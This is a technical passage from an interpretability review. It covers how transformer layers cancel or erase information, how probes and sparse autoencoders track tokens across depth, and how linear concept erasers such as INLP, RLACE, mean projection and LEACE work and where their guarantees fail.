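Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the stream for a few tokens, come closest in form. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes the extreme values, and the MLP in the 31st of 32 layers writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically add two to three orders of magnitude less to those coordinates. The late MLP clearly cancels what the early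 one wrote, but the canceled values hold very little information about the prompt. They keep almost fixed ratios to one another, and Sun and colleagues found that, after normalization, they give the affected tokens nearly constant vectors, which act much like fixed parameters of the model.

A weaker kind of cancellation is far more common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2. If both layers write vectors of similar length, the second cancels roughly a fifth of the first, far less than the 90.7 percent in GELU-4L. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When Patrawala and colleagues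 scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition depends on the earlier layer's output. They suggested that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer, having gathered more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested whether layers cancel earlier outputs to reject wrong features, and most of its results count against that idea. The paper replaced a layer's output with a random vector of the same length and measured how strongly the next layer opposed it. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, opposition at this generic rate would account for 55 to 70 percent of the effect. Random vectors with the same statistics as the earlier layer's outputs accounted for nearly all the rest. Only −2 to 12 percent was specific to what the layer had written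 for that token. The next layer's MLP also opposed the parts of the output that hurt the model's predictions about as strongly as the parts that helped, which is hard to reconcile with rejecting wrong features.

The result is less clear in models that cancel weakly. In three of them, the generic rate explained only 40 to 50 percent of the effect, which met a criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim that cancellation is mostly unspecific. But even in these models, the next layer opposed vectors that imitated the earlier layer's outputs more strongly than it opposed the real output, so the shortfall is not a sign that it selectively cancels particular content.

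Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced the effect to the MLPs' activation functions. In most recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate that scales its output. The usual activation functions, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate multiplies the neuron's output by a small negative number instead of zero. Many neurons write along the same direction they read, so when their gates are closed, they subtract a little of what is already in that direction. When they set these negative values to zero in one MLP at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine between that layer's output and the previous layer's rose from −0.22 to +0.03.

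This leak may also reconcile two earlier findings. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the stream it enters. In much of the first half of the model, the outputs pointed against the stream, which they interpreted as erasing features, while the second half strengthened what was there. But in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the weights of 12 models and found that neurons built to amplify the direction they read dominate the early-middle layers. Both findings can hold for those layers if these neurons weaken that direction whenever their gates are closed, a reversal that Gerstner and Schütze describe.

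Generic opposition of this kind does not necessarily make any feature harder to decode. If a layer shrinks everything in its input by a similar factor, it shrinks the noise along with the feature, and the ratio s/σ stays the same. For example, a layer that wrote −0.1 times the entire stream would have a cosine similarity of −1 with it, which that measure would treat as pure erasure. Yet the layer would delete nothing, and the next normalization would restore the original scale. Csordás and colleagues also caution that a layer may write new features while it erases old ones, which the cosine does not register, and that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the cosine harder to interpret.

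*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that individual neurons in the last MLP of Pythia-160M, a small research model, counteract one particular attention head, and do so less when that head is disabled. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports similar units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units that could respond to those neurons, 52 opposed their signal, and this opposition shrank roughly in proportion as the researchers gradually weakened the signal. These units already opposed the signal before any intervention, which may explain some of the apparent compensation by later layers after an ablation.

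That is the closest parallel in a modern model to the experiment on L0H2, because the opposing units respond to a known signal from a known source. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common such opposition is in general. They also measured the units' effect on the verdict, not how much of the signal remained in the stream. Some of the signal must have remained usable, since they tested only statements that the models judged correctly.

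## Probes that lose a feature from one layer to the next

Most evidence that transformers drop information comes from training a separate probe at each layer and plotting accuracy against depth. Unlike the projection ratio for a single head, this method tracks a feature regardless of which component writes it.

### How to read an accuracy curve

The method comes from image recognition. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classifiers on deeper layers separated the classes better. No layer can add information about the image, so the improvement meant only that the information became easier for a linear classifier to read. A drop in a probe's accuracy from one layer to the next may likewise mean only that the information became harder to read.

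A probe's accuracy can also drop because the probe itself fails. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear and small MLP probes on 25 models to identify the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In GPT-2 Small, the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 70.5 percent at three quarters of the model's depth to 7.5 percent at the end. The linear probe still reached 53.0 percent on the same vectors, so most of the drop came from the MLP probe.

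### Token erasure at the ends of words

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested what the vectors at pieces like these reveal about the surrounding tokens.

Linear probes were trained on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b at the embeddings, after every layer and at the final output. At each depth, five separate probes predicted the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. The training data were 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. This gives an average of 13 examples for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary and about 3 for each of the 128,000 in Llama-3-8b's.

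The main test used CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in", which the model should complete with "Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, the probes would no longer be able to recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens in the prompts, and on ordinary text from the Pile it declined gradually.

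Feucht and colleagues call this collapse "erasure". They found it again in 500 Wikipedia articles, both for names and for ordinary words that span several tokens, so the short CounterFact templates did not cause it.

### The erasure score

If erasure marks the points where a model assembles a word, the pattern should reveal which sequences the model treats as words. Feucht and colleagues therefore gave each sequence a score. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, it is

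ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and, for each one, the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). A drop is added if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside.

Suppose the text is "I watched Star Wars" and the sequence is "Star Wars", with these invented probabilities:

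| Vector at | Token to predict | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Wars | Star | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Wars | watched | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Star | watched | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Star | I | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.22.

For a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms concern tokens inside the sequence, so erasure alone can't raise the score above 2/5, or 0.4. For three tokens, the limit is 4/7, or 0.57. The highest-scoring sequences from the Pile include "storm", with two tokens and an average score of 0.716, and "lower case", with three tokens and 0.736. By this formula, scores that high require the tokens before the sequence to have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9, so the top of the ranking reflects something besides erasure.

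To extract a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues divided each document into non-overlapping segments, taking the highest-scoring ones first, and kept the multi-token segments that appeared more than once. From the 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b:

| Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Words of several tokens | 0.306 | 0.016 |
| Names of several tokens | 0.143 | 0.016 |

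Of the sequences, 44.9 percent were words or names, but the method missed more than 98 percent of the words and names in the articles. Using layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 reduced recall to 0.002 or 0.003.

For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this model's larger token vocabulary shifts its implicit vocabulary toward longer expressions, such as "gold medalists". But in one article the top-scoring segment was ". After the Games she commented", followed by a quotation mark, which is hard to see as a unit of meaning. They acknowledge that no authoritative list exists to check the results against. Erasure is clear on average, but the score is unreliable for individual words.

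### Overwritten, re-encoded or faint

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it builds a representation of the film. Information about the tokens could also remain in a new form that probes trained mostly on other positions can't decode, or in its old form but too weakly for the probes to detect.

Their checks address a different concern, that the probes saw too few names in training. Subject sequences and non-subject sequences appeared in the training data at similar rates, with a median of zero for both. The effect remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that appeared often. They also argue that if the probes were unfamiliar with names, accuracy would suffer at the first and middle tokens of a name as well. It does drop there, but much less.

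These checks make a simple training imbalance unlikely. They don't rule out re-encoding, and the median of zero shows why the probes might miss it. A probe that wasn't trained on "northeastern" can identify its tokens only if the model represents them in that word the same way it does elsewhere. If the vector has a direction for the whole word, the probe could not have learned that this direction implies "he" and "astern".

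A vector that represents the whole word would still carry information about its tokens. The tokenizer splits the word the same way each time, so anyone who can identify the word can work out its tokens. Overwriting the tokens with a word-level representation therefore also re-encodes them, so overwriting and re-encoding differ less than the terms suggest.

Probes can fail because the encoding changed between layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that most tokens in BERT remained identifiable across its 12 layers, but a mapping learned at layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. Mappings learned at later layers transferred well to earlier ones.

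Probe accuracy could also collapse if the feature only became fainter, because Feucht and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the right token ranked first. Suppose the right token's score is 6 on average, all 31,999 other tokens average 0, and every score has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe is then right about 96 percent of the time. If the right token's average is halved to 3, accuracy drops to about 14 percent and the feature looks erased, even though that token typically still ranks around 45th out of 32,000.

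A new probe trained only on the last tokens of multi-token words would help distinguish between these explanations. It is crucial to test the probe both on words from its training data and on words outside it.

| State of the earlier tokens | Original probe's ranking of the right token | New probe, familiar words | New probe, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, in their old form | Near the top | Succeeds | Succeeds |
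| Re-encoded token by token | Near chance | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Implied by the word as a whole | Near chance | Succeeds | Fails |
| Absent | Near chance | Fails | Fails |

These predictions are idealized. If the new encoding is nonlinear, the new probe must be nonlinear too, and any probe trained on limited data may miss a very faint signal. The injectivity theorem makes the case in the last row almost impossible in exact arithmetic, but it can happen on a computer because of rounding.

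### Getting the tokens back

The model itself can be a stronger decoder than a probe. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Given vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B regenerated all the word's tokens 64 percent of the time. It succeeded with a vector from at least one layer for 77.4 percent of words.

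Those layers fall within the range where Feucht and colleagues measured erasure in the same model. Neither group ran both tests on the same words, but the overlap makes it unlikely that the information was deleted for most of them. The 22.6 percent of words that were never recovered are harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to decode some vectors when they are supplied as input.

Kaplan and colleagues also found evidence that the model builds a word-level representation. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and for 85 percent of words the vector at the final piece came to resemble the embedding of the whole word. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5 percent of layers, the rate fell to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

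The model also uses these MLP outputs. When country names were split in two, Llama-2-7B named the right capital 88 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when Kaplan and colleagues removed random MLP outputs, and to 41 percent when they removed the ones that matched the country.

The word-level representation could be present alongside the tokens, so none of this establishes that it replaces them. Misspelled words would allow a sharper test, because the correct word doesn't determine the misspelling. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the vector at the end of a misspelled word matched the correct word about 40 percent of the time. If a probe could also recover the misspelling from those vectors, the vectors would have to contain more than the word's identity.

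*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) helps explain why a model might not need to keep a word's individual tokens in the vector at the word's last position. It reports that some attention heads attend to the last token of an earlier word and copy the word as a unit, while others copy one token at a time and attend to each token at its own position. Disabling the word-copying heads in Llama-2-7b damaged translation but not verbatim copying. Disabling the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense strings, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to repeat. The vector at "Wars" can therefore lose "Star" with little harm, because "Star" remains available one position earlier.

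Two other studies support the idea that word-level information builds up as individual tokens become harder to read. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed models text one character at a time and looked for the usual tokens in their hidden states. It found between 51.1 and 96.8 percent of them, depending on the model and dataset, though the measure is generous because it counts a token that appears among the top candidates at any position in the text. Zhao and colleagues, whose Rep2Text method reconstructs a passage from its last vector, found that in Llama-3.1-8B sentence structure was easiest to recover around layer 10 and names around layer 15, well after the depth at which the accuracy of Feucht and colleagues' probes had collapsed.

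### Curves that fall and rise again

Li and Subramani come closest to training probes at the positions where erasure occurs. When a word has several tokens, they use the vector at the last one. These are the linear probes' accuracies, in percent, for the dictionary form of English words at five depths:

| Model | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
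| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Llama-3-8B loses only 7 points in the first quarter of its depth, where the token probes had collapsed. A word-level representation would produce this result, but the sample also includes many single-token words, for which Feucht and colleagues reported no erasure.

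Li and Subramani attribute much of the linear probe's success on the real task to memorization, because halfway through Llama-3-8B the probe also scored 65.0 percent on a control task that assigned a random label to each word form. But the control result is also evidence that information survives, since the probe can reproduce a random label only if the word form can still be identified from the vector.

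Gemma's curve falls by 25 points and then recovers 10. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found the same shape in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Their linear probes identified the current token easily in the first layers and least accurately around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. They describe the middle layers as a phase of "transient re-encoding".

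If probe accuracy falls and then recovers at a later layer of a decoder-only model, that is good evidence that the information never left the token's vector. Voita and colleagues could explain the recovery in their masked model by information arriving from other tokens. But in a decoder, the vectors at earlier positions contain nothing about the current token beyond what the preceding text makes predictable. Attention can therefore bring back only that predictable part, and the rest must have been in the token's own vector all along. This argument doesn't apply to one of Rizwan and colleagues' embedding models, which uses full attention. If probe accuracy only falls, the information might still have been re-encoded in the same way, with no later layer where a probe detects it again.

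### Tracking sparse-autoencoder features

Probes require a researcher to choose a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a layer's vectors, with each direction counted as one feature, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers track features across layers by training an SAE at each layer and pairing the most similar directions, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes. That paper cites earlier work in which most features in the residual stream changed relatively little across layers.

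The first layers are an exception. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as lost if no direction in the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with it. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8 percent of layer 0 features had no match at layer 1, but only 16.0 percent of layer 1 features had no match at layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures for the same layers were 82.8 and 51.9 percent, and fewer than 5 percent of features were lost in later layers.

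A missing match is weak evidence of deletion, because matching compares two SAE dictionaries rather than the residual stream vectors themselves. The model may have rotated the direction, or the second SAE may have split the same content into different features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports an extreme case in transformers trained on single-cell gene activity. Only 2 to 3 percent of features matched one in the adjacent layer, yet biological content persisted because new features carried it at every layer. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) considers the possibility that a later feature depends jointly on an earlier feature and on what an MLP adds. Comparing directions in pairs is not designed to detect this joint dependence.

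The two measures can diverge widely in GPT-2 Small. Cho and colleagues found that 91 percent of the model's features for single words or tokens are at layer 0, just before most features lose their match. But a quarter of the way through the model, Li and Subramani's linear probe still identified the dictionary form of 73.7 percent of words.

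## Linear erasers and what they guarantee

Researchers also remove features on purpose. An eraser edits a model's vectors so that probes can no longer decode a chosen feature, ideally while changing the vectors as little as possible. Because researchers choose the edit, they can sometimes prove what a probe cannot find afterwards, which they can never do from an accuracy curve. The best-known erasers, INLP, RLACE, mean projection and LEACE, all target linear probes.

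A small example brings out how they differ. Suppose each vector has two coordinates:

x = (z + n, n)

The feature z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the first coordinate contains z, but subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise, so z can be read without error. A good eraser would remove z and keep n.

### INLP: one classifier after another

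Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature.
2. Project the vectors so that the classifier's output no longer varies. For a binary feature the classifier has one weight vector w, and the projection replaces x with x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the most common class.

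Each round costs one dimension for a binary feature and up to k dimensions for a feature with k classes.

In the example, the best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2), which still contains the feature. If n follows a bell curve, guessing z from the sign of either coordinate is right 69 percent of the time. A second round of INLP removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which erases the feature along with everything else.

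Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from the vectors in GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, but later work found that removing one direction was enough.

INLP needs so many rounds because the direction that best predicts a feature is usually not the direction along which the classes differ on average. A classifier also puts weight on coordinates that help it cancel noise, like the second coordinate in the example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem with support vector machines, the classifiers INLP usually trains. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between two classes, so the points near the gap determine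 its direction, and most points inside each class have no influence on it.

### RLACE and mean projection

RLACE searches directly for a small subspace whose removal defeats every linear predictor. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game. A predictor with weights θ tries to make its loss small, while a projection P, which may remove only k dimensions, tries to make it large:

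min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(zᵢ, θ · Pxᵢ)

If the loss is squared error, the exact solution to the game between the predictor and the projection P is to remove the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the feature. Classification has no such formula, and the projections that remove exactly k dimensions are hard to search because they don't form a convex set. RLACE therefore searches the smallest convex set that contains them. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and one that changes P to make its predictions worse, and it moves P back into the set after each change.

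Ravfogel and colleagues tested both methods on BERT's vectors for short online biographies, from which they wanted to remove the person's gender while keeping the profession:

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5 percent, so RLACE achieved by removing one direction what INLP achieved by removing about a hundred. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models when it tried to erase information about whether an answer was correct. It measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. RLACE reduced AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. After 32 rounds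 of INLP, AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

Mean projection is simpler than either. For a feature with two classes, Haghighatkhah and colleagues average the vectors in each class and project out the difference between the averages. A feature with k classes needs k − 1 projections. On GloVe vectors labeled male, female or neutral, a linear classifier had 34.1 percent accuracy after mean projection, compared with 34.9 percent after INLP and 33.3 percent for guessing.

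In the example, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so mean projection deletes the first coordinate and returns (0, n). RLACE with k = 1 gives the same result.

### When a feature is linearly guarded

*Null It Out* defined linear guardedness by accuracy: no linear classifier may beat guessing the most common class. *LEACE* defines it by loss instead, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as log loss or squared error. With that definition, the following three conditions are equivalent:

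- No linear predictor of the feature achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with every class label.

If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant under a convex loss. Suppose we replace the prediction of a linear predictor b + Wx for each vector with its average prediction for that vector's class. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the loss. Since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for class i is b + W E[X | Z = i], which is the same for every class when the means are equal. The averaged predictor is therefore a constant, and its loss is no higher than the original predictor's.

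For the other direction, it is enough to look at log loss. Let pᵢ be the share of examples in class i. The best constant predictor gives class i the probability pᵢ. Now let the score for class i also depend on the vector, through a weight vector wᵢ that starts at zero. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to wᵢ is

E[(pᵢ − Zᵢ) X] = pᵢ (E[X] − E[X | Z = i])

where Zᵢ is 1 for examples in class i and 0 for all others. If the mean of class i differs from the overall mean, the gradient is not zero, and a small step against it beats the constant predictor. The constant can be optimal only if the means are equal.

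The third condition follows from the definition of covariance, since Cov(X, Zᵢ) = pᵢ (E[X | Z = i] − E[X]).

The theorem explains why mean projection, which makes the class means equal by construction, works in one step. It also shows that linear guardedness is a weak condition. The earlier feature that depends on whether two signs agree is linearly guarded before any erasure, so an eraser that removes only covariance would leave it just as readable to an MLP.

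The theorem also does not guarantee that a linear classifier's accuracy falls to chance. Suppose one class has 99 points at +1 and one at −99, and the other has 99 points at −1 and one at +99. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower log loss than a constant, because the added loss on the two outliers would outweigh any gain on the other points. Yet guessing the class from the sign is right 99 percent of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognized that outliers can distort mean projection, and proposed a variant that uses a multidimensional median. They proved that this variant forces any linear classifier to make at least a certain number of errors, but the median is very slow to compute in high dimensions, and they recommend the mean in practice.

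### The LEACE formula

Many projections equalize the class means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least.

Let μ be the mean vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and C the matrix of covariances between the vector's coordinates and the class labels. An eraser of the form Px + b turns C into PC, so by the theorem it guards the feature exactly when PC = 0. Among all such erasers, LEACE minimizes the mean squared distance between the original and the edited vector. It does this in three steps:

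1. Whiten. Subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. Project. In these coordinates, the covariance with the labels is WC. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WC span, and apply it to isolate the part of the vector that correlates with the feature.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply that part by W⁻¹ and subtract the result from the original vector.

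Together, these steps give

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − μ)

If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.

No other choice gives a smaller mean squared change. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and the whitened axes can be rotated so that only the first few correlate with the feature. An edited coordinate must give those few a weight of zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. It is therefore smallest when the edit sets the weights on those first few axes to zero and leaves the others alone. The same formula is optimal even if the distance measure counts some directions more than others.

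For a binary feature, C is a single vector c, and the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c · [a · (x − μ)] / (a · c), with a = Σ⁻¹c

Here a is, up to scale, the weight vector that least-squares regression would use to predict the feature, and c points along the difference between the class means. LEACE uses a to calculate how much to subtract and c as the direction to subtract along. Mean projection uses c for both the amount and the direction, while INLP uses a for both if its classifier is a least-squares regression.

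In the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), c = (1, 0) and a = (1, −1). Then a · x = z and a · c = 1, so LEACE subtracts (z, 0) and returns (n, n).

| Eraser | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection, or RLACE with one direction | (0, n) | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 |

*LEACE* uses a version of this example to explain why the best projection is oblique rather than orthogonal. Earlier work assumed that an orthogonal projection did the least damage because it moves each vector to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the condition PC = 0 fixes only the direction that the projection must flatten, not the subspace the vectors land in. Mean projection puts them on the vertical axis, where the first coordinate is always zero. With LEACE they land on the diagonal, so the first coordinate is n, the best available reconstruction of z +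 n that does not use z.

The two results contain the same information, since (0, n) and (n, n) can each be computed from the other. More generally, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two projections map the same directions to zero, linear models retrained on their outputs without regularization make identical predictions. The smaller edit matters when the output goes to something that isn't retrained, such as the model's own next layer, whose weights were trained on the original vectors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead chooses the subspace to keep the covariance between the vectors and a task label exactly the same.

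### How much else each eraser changes

*LEACE* compared the methods on BERT's representation of part of speech, with 18 tags. After 20 rounds, INLP had reduced the rank of the vectors by 360, nearly half of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE reduced the rank by 17, the most it ever needs for 18 classes. Each example's labels sum to 1, so the 18 columns of C sum to zero and C has rank at most 17.

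Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer made a fuller comparison, also on BERT, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). They erased grammatical dependency relations (41 classes), fine part-of-speech tags (45) and coarse ones (12). To measure side effects, they computed the cosine similarity between each vector before and after erasure, and compared INLP with the same number of projections in random directions.

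| | Dependency relations | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions removed by mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Cosine similarity after INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| After as many random projections as INLP | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| After mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| After LEACE | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

For the coarse tags, INLP changed the vectors about as much as 240 random projections did. For the other two features, it left very little of the original vectors, reducing their rank from 739 to 110 for one and 122 for the other, so any effect on the model's behavior could come from the loss of almost anything the vectors contained. For these two features, the random projections damaged BERT's word predictions more than INLP did.

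The number of rounds INLP needs also depends partly on chance. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed more projections than the original experiments did, and attributed the difference to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights.

Some of their measurements are rough. They recorded a rise of 17 in rank after mean projection removed the coarse tags. Linear projection cannot raise the rank of a set of vectors, so the rise must come from the software's threshold for treating tiny values as zero. After LEACE, a probe identified coarse tags 25.9 percent of the time, but a well-trained probe should do at least as well as always guessing the most common tag, which would have been right 31.8 percent of the time. The difference between INLP and the other two methods is still far too large for either problem to explain.

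Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already found signs that INLP's later rounds are close to random. Similarities between GloVe vectors matched human judgments of word similarity better after INLP than after mean projection, with a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373, but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement. Once the first few rounds have removed most of the signal, a new classifier has little left to fit except accidental patterns in its training data, so a researcher can learn little about the feature from its direction.

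### Why a fresh probe can succeed again

An eraser has to estimate the class means from a finite sample. The theorem applies exactly to that sample, so a linear probe trained on the same vectors can do no better than a constant prediction, and its failure provides no evidence about other data. A probe trained on a new sample from the same source may do better, because the true class means still differ slightly after erasure.

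He and colleagues measured this on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. When they trained and tested a linear probe on the photographs used to fit LEACE, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. When they trained it on other photographs and tested it on a third set, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.538 and 0.554.

They show that the squared distance left between the class means grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples used to fit the eraser. A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. In whitened coordinates, each of two equally common classes has a variance of about 1 in every direction. The average of n/2 vectors is then off by about 2/n in squared distance per dimension, so the estimated difference between the class means is off by about 4d/n in total. Projecting out the estimated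 difference leaves an error of about this size in the true one. If the classes follow bell curves, the best linear probe then achieves

AUROC ≈ Φ(√(2d/n))

with Φ(x) again the share of a standard bell curve below x.

He and colleagues used 768-dimensional vectors and fitted each eraser on about 93,000 images. For these values the formula gives 0.55, close to what they found. Many of their attributes were not evenly split, which would raise the figure, but their probes learned from limited data, which would lower it.

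For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 0.54 if the eraser is fitted on a million examples and 0.82 if it is fitted on 10,000. The second figure assumes that the feature was strongly encoded before erasure and that the probe has unlimited fresh data, so a real probe would usually find less. Even so, an eraser fitted on a few thousand vectors can leave substantial linearly readable information while passing every test on the data it was fitted on. Rare classes make this worse, because the error in a class mean depends on the number of examples in that class.

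The obvious precaution is to use three separate samples, one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to test it.

### Subgroups, new inputs and other layers

The guarantee also does not extend to subsets of the data. Class means can be equal over a whole dataset and still differ within part of it, and more data does not fix this. *Null It Out* gives the example of biographies from which a linear classifier cannot predict gender overall but can among the nurses.

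He and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They studied chest X-rays and tried to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Suppose the erased vectors still have a direction along which images with a collapsed lung score higher. Images with a tube would then score higher on average too, and a linear probe could use that to detect the tube. To make the averages equal, the eraser has to introduce an offset between images with and without a tube that share a diagnosis, for instance by making collapsed lungs with a tube score lower than those without. A probe that has access to the diagnosis can then use the offset to detect the tube.

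This happened even when they fitted LEACE on the same vectors they tested, so sampling error was not the cause. A linear probe given the diagnosis detected the tube weakly, with an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnostic group and 0.530 in the other. A variant of LEACE that removes the covariance within each group lowered the AUROCs to 0.502 and 0.483, but it loses the guarantee for the dataset as a whole.

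The guarantee may also fail on inputs unlike the fitting data. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) describes a mild case in Llama-3.1-8B, where LEACE removed language identity from sentence vectors at layer 12. Sentences in the languages used for fitting mixed together, but those in other languages still formed loose clusters by language, so the eraser generalized only partly.

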